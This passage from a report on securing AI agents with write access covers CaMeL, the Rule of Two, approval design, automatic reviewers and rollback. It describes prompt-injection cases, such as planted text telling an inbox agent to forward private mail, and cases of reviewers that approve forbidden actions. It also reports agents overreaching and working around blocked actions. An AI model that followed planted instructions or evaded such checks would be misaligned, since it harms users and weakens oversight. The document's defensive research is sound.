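Fokou lists several attacks the design can miss. The engine checks the command that runs a script but not the script's contents, so an agent could write a harmful script and then run it. The design doesn't cover a flood of individually valid actions, so it still needs caps. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email. If an attacker takes over the engine, every protection fails.

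The design is also weaker against overreach. The judging model doesn't receive the conversation, so an attacker has less text with which to mislead it, but it also can't check an action against what the user asked for. It would judge a $38 refund on order 5521 the same way whether or not anyone wanted the refund.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Since nobody can yet detect every planted instruction, a company can instead limit what such an instruction could achieve. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties, and an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of them in the same session:

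- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

Meta's example is an agent that manages an inbox. A spam message contains instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack requires all three properties, so removing any one blocks it. The agent could read only messages from trusted senders, work with no private data, or send nothing until a person has checked it. If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or another reliable form of validation.

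The support agent has all three, since it reads strangers' messages, sees customers' orders and moves money. Replacing the refund tool with one that stores a request for an employee would satisfy the rule. `refund_item` might also satisfy it, if the policy check counts as reliable validation and the money can go only to the card used for the purchase. An attacker who misled the agent could then gain little more than a refund on their own purchase.

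The rule is easy to remember and apply at the design stage, but it covers only attacks. Meta says the rule doesn't deal with agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and doesn't replace least privilege. One of Meta's own examples is a coding agent that can access and change production systems, which satisfies the rule as long as developers filter out untrusted text. Such an agent could still delete a production database by accident, much as Replit's agent did.

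Meta allows an agent to get a different pair of properties by starting a new session with an empty context. But notes saved in the old session could still carry planted text into the new one.

### CaMeL: keeping track of where data came from

The Rule of Two takes an ability away from the agent. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent read untrusted text and act in the same run, but prevents that text from determining which actions the agent takes. It builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program, but never receives the untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values, but has no tools.

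If an employee asks for a refund on the broken item in ticket 8812, the privileged model might write:

```
ticket = read_ticket(8812)
order  = look_up_order(ticket.order)
item   = quarantined_model("Which item is broken?", ticket)
refund_item(item)
```

A special interpreter runs this program. The ticket may contain an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, but the program has no step that sends email, and the ticket can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can still determine which of the planned branches the program takes.

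A dishonest customer could also change the values, for example by getting the quarantined model to answer "the pans" instead of "the teapot". The interpreter therefore records which sources each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. A policy might let text from a ticket determine which item is selected from the customer's own order, but not which card receives the money.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to mark a variable that reveals a secret. If a program changes a variable only when a secret condition is true, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the change happens. When the condition is false, the variable stays unmarked, although its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. In the paper's tests without policy checks, two attacks also succeeded on a task that told the agent to follow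 a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any tool.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted instructions, while completing a comparable number of tasks. Tests in 2026 found a much larger drop in the number of tasks completed.

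| Tasks | Completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks from AgentDojo, policy checks on | 18 of 48 runs | About twice as many with the checks off |
| All 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks | 29 | 59 with a rival system, SecureClaw |
| 112 industrial maintenance tasks, no policy checks | 21.6 percentage points fewer, averaged over five models | The same models without CaMeL |

The banking figures come from Garby and colleagues, and CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that used policy checks. The second row is from *SecureClaw* (2026), where CaMeL also stopped all 629 attacks. *SecureClaw* promotes a competing design and tested an adapted version of CaMeL, so the comparison may understate what CaMeL can do. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the maintenance tasks. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models they tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better models may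 reduce the loss further.

Much of the loss comes from planning before seeing the data. When a result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL's program can't. In several maintenance tasks, a helper agent also couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates and returned nearby ones, and the fixed program used them without detecting the mismatch. If the next step were a write, it would change the wrong record.

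The design doesn't fit tasks whose steps are in the untrusted data, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies as the hard case. Customer support is partly like this, because the agent doesn't know whether a ticket calls for a refund, a replacement or an apology until the ticket has been read. A company could write a branch for each common request and send everything else to an employee.

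### CaMeL's successors

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. For example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the applicant database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first agent safely handles the summary as data, but then pastes the summary into a request to a second agent. The second agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction and adds emailing the data to its task. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter keeps text from tools out of the instructions.

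On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The change lowered completion of the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points. But with no added defence, GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack and Fable 5 all but 1.5%. For those models, giving up 13 points of completed work to stop these particular attacks would not be worthwhile. The stronger reason to use such a design is that control-flow integrity doesn't depend on an attack's wording, which an attacker can keep changing.

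Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that untrusted data can't influence protected actions unless the program explicitly permits it. The planning model can give that permission for a particular value, but only before it sees any untrusted data. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. However, the proof doesn't prevent the planning model from granting permission too freely.

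In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking the source can't separate a real bill from a false one when the user has authorised the agent to pay whatever the file says. A spending cap or a list of approved payees can at least limit the loss.

Each of CaMeL's policies also applies to one call at a time, so it can't naturally express a rule about a whole run, such as requiring a confirmation to the customer after every refund. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a formal language for such rules. None of these systems prevents ordinary mistakes by the planning model, which can misread the employee's request and write the wrong program even when there is no attacker.

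### What official guidance recommends

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for giving an AI system more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs. In December 2025 it published a separate list of ten risks for agents, including tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privileges. According to Fokou, that list introduced the principle of "least agency", under which an agent has to earn its autonomy. The principle goes further than least privilege because it also limits how independently an agent can use its permissions. For example, if two agents have the same permission to issue refunds, the one that needs an employee's approval for each refund has less agency.

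The six national agencies agree on narrow permissions, but their 2026 guidance is stricter about which jobs to automate. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of automating it. This advice makes more sense as a starting point than as a literal rule, which would exclude a support agent that sees customers' addresses and issues refunds. The same document recommends extending an agent's access in stages. It also recommends human approval and agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for them.

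The NCSC put more weight on containment in its August advice, which followed several incidents of agents taking unsanctioned actions. It told organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent program, and to make sure they could halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reported that the NCSC had already recommended in May giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time.

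The six agencies recommend some limits that hold whatever the model does, such as expiring credentials, and some measures that depend on a model's judgement, such as filters for planted instructions and a second agent that checks the first. They give no figures for how much each one helps. A company with little time should start with the limits that don't depend on a model.

### Permissions for the support agent

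Suppose customers of the kitchenware company log in and select an order when they open a ticket, so the program knows which order each ticket concerns. The company could then set these permissions, with figures to suit its own sales:

| Tool or resource | What the agent may do | What the software refuses |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Read the ticket for this run | Other customers' tickets |
| `look_up_order` | Read the items, prices and delivery status of the ticket's order | Other orders; card details |
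| `save_draft` | Store a reply for an employee to check | Sending the reply |
| `refund_item` | Return an item's recorded price to the card that paid, once per item and up to $50 per order | Any other amount, card or order; deliveries more than 30 days old |
| Credentials | Use these four tools in production for 15 minutes | Everything else, including changes to permissions |
| Network | Connect to the ticket, order and payment systems | All other addresses |
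| Caps | Take 20 steps per run; with all runs counted together, issue 20 refunds an hour and $500 a day | Anything above a cap, which goes to an employee |
| Log | Nothing; the surrounding program records each call and its result | Reading, editing or deleting entries |
| Database commands, command line, outgoing email | Nothing | Every call |

With these permissions, the agent can't confuse order 5521 with order 5512, because it never supplies an order number. A planted message saying that refund limits no longer apply can't get the $90 of pans refunded, because the refund would exceed the $50 limit. The refund that nobody asked for is harder to stop, because refunding a $38 teapot from a recent order meets every rule. The company can prevent it by leaving `refund_item` out of any run that an employee starts only to draft a reply. If a customer falsely claims that a teapot is broken, the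 software will still refund the $38.

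## When is approval before an action a real safeguard?

Approval adds to the fixed limits only if the person notices something the software can't check. An employee who looked at the customer's photo before each refund, for example, might notice that a teapot isn't broken, which the kitchenware company's software can't do. But people who approve many actions in a row notice surprisingly little.

### Forms of approval

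In the strictest arrangement, the program pauses before every write and continues only if a person approves. Until August 2026, Claude Code worked this way by default for shell commands and file changes.

A person can instead approve a whole plan before the agent starts, which is a good time to catch a misunderstood request. However, a plan to "refund the broken item" doesn't show which item the agent will choose after reading the order.

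With exceptions-only approval, software lets routine actions through and sends the rest to a person. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system in which a language model decides which actions need approval. The model is instructed to require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, and whenever it is unsure. The agent can enter an ordinary search query without approval but needs a person's consent to type sensitive information into a web page.

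The last option is to review actions afterwards. This suits file edits that version control can reverse, but it can't prevent a payment. Reviewing also requires a record of what the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

One agent can have different kinds of review for different actions. An employee already reads and sends every reply the support agent drafts, so each reply gets individual approval. The company could review refunds of up to $50 after they are issued and have an employee approve larger ones beforehand.

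### What the reviewer needs to see

A request for approval can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer would have to know where the file's contents came from to see the problem.

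To test what helps, Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the approval screen. Each of 80 volunteers used one version to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
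| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. Stating the combined effect may have helped more, but with 20 people per version the difference could be due to chance. Stating it made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where the two fuller screens each led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30.

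A reviewer judging a write needs the exact target, the effect, whether anyone can undo it, and the agent's reason. For a refund, the screen might look like this:

```
Approve this refund?
Target:          teapot, order 5521, card used for purchase
Effect:          $38.00 leaves the company's account today
Can it be undone: only if the customer pays it back
Evidence:        delivered 2 days ago; no earlier refund;
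                 customer's message and photo attached
Agent's reason:  item arrived broken
```

Everything except the last line should come from the company's own systems. The agent's reason can reveal that the agent has misread the ticket, but a fluent reason can also persuade a reviewer to accept a bad action. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its automatic reviewer reads, partly to prevent this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that approval prompts show whether the user could recover from the action.

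Many approval prompts show too little for the user to judge the action. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file damage and leaks, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 cases. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. An approval must also cover only the action shown. If the agent changes the amount from $38 to $90 after the user approves, the program should ask again.

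### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but they may be objecting to the approach rather than to any danger.

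An experiment in the same post provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, but that is a weaker explanation for the decline during sessions.

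Carefully reviewing an agent's code doesn't seem to make developers much less likely to approve its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

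Some users turn off approval prompts entirely. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy is more favourable to experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in, and it argues against rules that require approval of every action.

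Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It makes sense for work that a person can stop halfway and correct, but not for the request that deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds. Only about 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible, so a company could require approval for those and let people interrupt the rest, provided it could reliably identify the irreversible ones first.

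### Two hundred requests or ten

Suppose an agent makes 200 approval requests a day, one of which is harmful. An employee who reviews all of them approves nearly everything and catches the harmful one 10% of the time, which is between the testers' early and late rates. At 16 seconds each, the reviews take about 53 minutes a day.

Now suppose software selects the ten riskiest requests and lets the other 190 run. The employee sees the full evidence for each of the ten and catches the harmful one 60% of the time if it is there. At 33 seconds each, this takes under six minutes. If s is the chance that the selection includes the harmful request and d is the chance that the employee then catches it, then:

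chance of stopping the harmful action = s × d

| Requests the employee sees | Chance that they include the harmful one (s) | Chance of stopping it | Harmful actions that run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 100% | 10% | 90 |
| Ten, perfect selection | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| Ten, good selection | 83% | 50% | 50 |
| Ten, mediocre selection | 50% | 30% | 70 |
| Ten, poor selection | 17% | 10% | 90 |
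| Ten, chosen at random | 5% | 3% | 97 |

Selection can miss the harmful request fairly often and still beat reviewing everything, because the employee reviewing all 200 requests catches so few harmful ones. Someone who caught 50% of harmful requests among all 200 would do as well as the employee with good selection, but would need much more time. If selection misses the harmful request, the employee won't catch it, however carefully they review the ten that were selected.

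*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured roughly the same 60% under easier conditions. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, including seven that nobody had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a model selected ten actions for approval, including all seven unrequested ones, and people blocked 53.9% of the seven. Selection cut the number of prompts almost in half with little apparent loss of protection, but people didn't get better at spotting overreach. Some people may also have allowed an unrequested action because they wanted it.

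A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose to decide each time for 114 of their 140 rules, and when they did, they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. A standing rule saves effort only if the user is willing to choose "always" or "never".

The employee may also see more than ten requests a day. The fast first stage of Anthropic's automatic reviewer flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of unwanted ones. At those rates, the employee would see about 18 requests a day and stop the harmful action 56% of the time.

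If the agent makes a harmful request only once a month, the employee will see about 300 selected requests for every harmful one, and fatigue may return. A company can measure this by occasionally inserting fake dangerous requests that run nothing, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

### When a model does the reviewing

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automatic reviewer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan. Actions that can't change anything and edits inside the project folder run without review. A language model checks the rest, including shell commands, before they run. The first stage of this check gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

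| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | Unwanted actions missed, out of 52 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets through more unwanted actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

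When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This limits the disruption from false alarms. But participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* sometimes felt that an agent was overstepping when it found a way around their refusal, because they had objected to the action's purpose and not just its method.

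An automatic reviewer is faster and cheaper than a person. Anthropic says it adds a small number of tokens (units of text) to each call, and nobody has to be at a desk when the agent makes a request. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, and the rate stayed the same however long the session had lasted. But its decisions can vary between runs. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code's reviewer checked the same 24 forbidden actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

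In Anthropic's experiment, adding a person to the automatic reviewer would have caught few additional dangerous commands. The reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%, compared with about 15% of the ones the reviewer blocked. The commands the reviewer missed were evidently harder for people to catch too, so a company can't assume that a person and a model will make unrelated mistakes.

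These results don't show that models are better than careful people, because they compare auto mode with testers who were mostly approving actions without checking them. Anthropic also published them while making auto mode the default. It reports that among sessions flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic concedes in its engineering account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

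### Mistakes the agent and its reviewer share

A second model is a weak check on the first if both lack the same information. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the automatic reviewer approved the proposal.

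Across these tasks, the reviewers approved 54% of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

Using a different model as the reviewer didn't solve this. Qwen Code used one model as both agent and reviewer, while Codex used two different models and still missed more forbidden actions. Yang and colleagues tested nine models as reviewers under a common procedure. Even the model that best distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones missed 29% of the forbidden actions and blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

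Stating the rule helped far more. When one added sentence said whose files and which part of the system the task covered, the reviewers missed between 8% and 26% of those 132 actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. In the common procedure, misses fell to 2% when the reviewer could also read the results of earlier lookups, since a command to cancel job 4471 doesn't show who owns the job. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rule stated, they proposed no forbidden actions.

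The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so its miss rates will be too high for clearly worded work. But even a moderate share of ambiguous cases would make the selection step in the earlier example much worse. If half of the harmful requests involved an unstated rule, and the reviewer missed 80% of those and 17% of the rest, it would miss 49% overall, about the same as the mediocre selection in the table.

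Hossain and colleagues found something similar with a monitor that doesn't call a language model. It records which files each new file came from and compares the next action with the user's stated policy. With one small open model as the agent, the monitor cut runs that ended in a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 30 when it didn't have the user's policy.

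The person who wrote the request has an advantage here, because they know whose files they meant and a colleague reading the same vague sentence doesn't. Questions about what a task covers should go to the person who set it, preferably before the agent starts.

### Sign-off rules at Amazon

Amazon has twice tightened its reviews after outages that news reports linked to AI. The first was the Kiro outage in December 2025, which affected a service that helps customers track their cloud spending. Amazon said the misconfigured access controls could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with manual work, but it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the engineers involved had not needed approval from a second person, which Amazon would normally require.

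The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. This matters because approving access is different from approving a change. Once a colleague has approved an engineer's access, an agent using it could make many changes that nobody else sees.

The second round followed outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, reported losses of 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, then announced a 90-day reset for about 335 critical systems. Under what he called "controlled friction", engineers had to document each change, get two people to review it, and put it through automated checks.

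Amazon disputes that AI caused these outages. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting.

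The reset and the denial are compatible because the reported rules cover any change to a critical system, no matter who or what wrote it. The reports date from the start of the reset, so they can't show whether the reset reduced outages.

In the wiki incident, there was already a person between the AI tool and the live system, but that person trusted the tool's advice. A second reviewer would have helped only by checking the advice against something other than the same wiki. According to the internal documents, the 5 March outage happened because someone deployed a change without going through the formal approval process. Requiring two reviewers instead of one wouldn't prevent that unless the deployment system rejects changes that lack a recorded approval.

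## How far can a harmful write be undone?

Limits and approvals let some harmful writes through, so a company also needs a way to recover from them. Inside a single database, software can often reverse a change completely. Once the change has reached a customer or another company's system, software can usually only offset it. Recovery methods for agents draw on three older techniques: transactions, snapshots and sagas.

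### Transactions, snapshots and sagas

A transaction groups several database changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. The kitchenware company's software might record a refund in two tables like this:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE items SET status = 'refunded' WHERE order_no = 5521 AND item = 'teapot';
INSERT INTO refunds (order_no, amount) VALUES (5521, 38);
COMMIT;
```

If the program crashes before `COMMIT`, the database discards both changes, so the refund can't appear in one table and be missing from the other. Transactions also stop programs running at the same time from interfering with each other, and committed changes survive a crash. But these guarantees cover only the company's own database, and `ROLLBACK` can't undo the $38 payment, which goes through a separate system. Protocols such as two-phase commit can coordinate a transaction across several systems, but they add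 overhead and can leave agents waiting on each other, as Chang and Geng point out in *SagaLLM* (2025).

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it reverses whatever the agent did to that system afterwards, and nobody has to write a separate undo for each kind of action. But restoring it also reverses everyone else's changes since the snapshot.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas, which handle work that takes too long or involves too many systems for a single transaction. A saga is a chain of steps T₁, …, Tₙ. Each step Tᵢ takes effect by itself and has a compensating action Cᵢ that offsets it. If step Tⱼ fails, the program runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁, working backwards from the last step that succeeded.

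### A refund that fails at the third step

Suppose the program around the support agent handles each refund as a saga:

| Step | Action | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund $38 to the customer's card | Charge the card $38 | Two entries on the customer's statement, and possibly a dispute |
| 2 | Mark the teapot as refunded | Mark it as not refunded | Both changes in the record's history |
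| 3 | Email a standard confirmation | Email a correction | A customer who has read both emails |

The first two steps succeed, but the mail server rejects the customer's email address because it was mistyped. A program that follows the saga strictly will now correct the order record and then charge the card $38. The company's systems are consistent again, but the customer has lost the refund for a broken teapot.

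In this case the program should go forward instead, by trying the email again or asking an employee to phone the customer. Going back makes sense if the second step fails because the record shows that a colleague has already refunded the teapot. A developer therefore has to decide for each type of failure whether the saga should go forward or back.

Changing the order of the steps helps too. Suppose the program first marks the teapot as "refund pending", then sends the money, and emails the customer last. If the payment fails, only the mark has to be removed, and nobody outside the company will have noticed anything. If the program crashes halfway, the mark also shows the next run that a payment may be under way.

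A saga gives less protection than a transaction because other programs can see the unfinished work between its first and last steps. Another run might read that the teapot has been refunded and close the ticket, and the compensating actions above would not reopen it. A compensating action can also fail, so it needs to be safe to repeat, for example by using an idempotency key.

Chang and Geng applied this design to language-model agents. In their travel example, models plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, and the user approves the itinerary. The program then builds a saga of five bookings and pairs each with a cancellation that follows the supplier's rules, including any fee. It also records which bookings depend on which others. If the Cologne hotel is full, the program can work out which earlier bookings to cancel and have the models replan only that part of the trip. Because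 the cancellations are defined in advance, nobody has to rely on a model to invent one after something goes wrong.

The evidence for SagaLLM is limited, however. In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared it with four stand-alone models on scheduling puzzles, so it cancelled only entries in a plan. The most useful result came from a puzzle in which a driver called Pat reached the airport at 12:40 and news of a traffic jam arrived at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat setting off for the airport at 1:00, even though Pat was already there. A model that loses track of completed steps can't reliably identify which ones need compensation, so the surrounding program should keep a record of them.

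### Reverting a repair that makes things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a system of agents that repairs failures in cloud services without a person's help. The two agents that detect and diagnose the failure have read-only access. A third carries out the repair, and a fourth undoes it if necessary.

STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by measuring the severity of the failure before and after it:

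severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a total crash counts as infinitely severe. A repair can include up to 20 commands. If severity at the end is no higher than at the start, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with these cases:

| Repair | Severity before | Partway through | At the end | Result |
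|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Kept |
| Upgrade a service in stages | 15 | 22 | 11 | Kept |
| Install a faulty version | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

The rule tolerates a temporary rise, which many repairs need, because a service may have to stop before it can restart.

Before each change, STRATUS records the command, the affected resource and that resource's current state on a stack. The undo agent works through the stack from the newest entry to the oldest, restoring each resource. This reverses only what the repair touched, whereas restoring a snapshot would reverse the whole system. STRATUS also refuses any command that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. When an agent asks to delete a file, for example, the tool moves it to a backup volume instead.

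Chen and colleagues prove that severity after any completed repair never exceeds its starting value, because reading changes nothing, STRATUS keeps a repair only if it hasn't raised severity, and undoing a repair restores the earlier state. They assume the last part and acknowledge that perfect undo is hard to achieve where a change involves an application's own data or an outside system. The proof also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. While severity stands at 24, other agents can't see the intermediate state, but customers may well notice that the service is down.

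A more serious weakness is that the rule protects only what the severity score measures. A repair that deletes last year's invoices may set off no alert and leave every machine healthy, so STRATUS would keep it. This is the flawed-check problem again, and a false pass can mean that nobody tries to undo the damage before the backup volume is emptied.

In tests with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two sets of simulated cloud failures. Evidence from live use is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, found that evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent systems comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

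### Restoring the agent together with its files

STRATUS restores the system but does not specify what the agent should remember afterwards. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files at every model call. An agent that gets stuck can list these checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what it has learned. The program then restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note.

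In one task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and produce a catalogue without altering six deliberately damaged test files. It ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. When it had to continue from that point, it created new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its finished repairs, used the right mode and met all ten.

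Zhuang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks:

| What happens when the agent is stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| It starts again from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
| Files and context both go back, with a note | 87.8% |
| Only the context goes back, with a note | 43.9% |
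| Only the files go back, with a note | 65.9% |
| Files and context both go back, without a note | 51.2% |

Rewinding only the context was much worse than not rewinding at all, presumably because the agent's history then no longer matched its files.

The size of the gain depends on the tasks. Zhuang and colleagues built this benchmark themselves, and many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, AgentRewind raised the completion rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agents also received an accurate message about the first unmet requirement after every failed submission, whereas a support agent that has refunded the wrong order may get no such message.

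The same experiments also tested prevention instead of recovery, by having a small model review each action and block those it considered unsafe. With this reviewer, GPT-5.4 completed only 34.1% of the tasks. A better reviewer would presumably have lowered the completion rate less, but where files are easy to restore, letting the agent make mistakes and undo them can work better than checking every step.

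### Keeping the lesson and dropping the stale belief

The note that survives a rewind can cause trouble. Suppose an agent is merging duplicate tickets in a test copy of the company's database. It merges ticket 8840 into ticket 8812, then discovers that merging has deleted the customer's photos, and the program restores the database. The lesson that merging deletes photos is still true, but the belief that ticket 8840 no longer exists is now false. If the agent carries both forward, it may leave the duplicate in place.

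Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, designed a memory that separates the two. It sits outside the checkpoints and has four parts, shown here with the ticket example:

| Part of the memory | Example | What happens at a restore |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Merge duplicates without losing anything | Stays fixed |
| How the environment behaves | Merging two tickets deletes the photos on the second | The program adds to it |
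| What earlier attempts achieved | The first attempt found the duplicates by searching for order numbers | The program adds to it |
| Why the last attempt failed | It merged the tickets before copying the photos | The new explanation replaces the old one |

The memory leaves out the current state, which the agent has to get from the restored context and database. The instructions for the model that writes the memory include the rule "Never claim the present". They also require the model to state the conditions under which something failed. If the memory contained only "merging doesn't work", the agent might give up on merging in its next attempt, even though merging would have worked after copying the photos.

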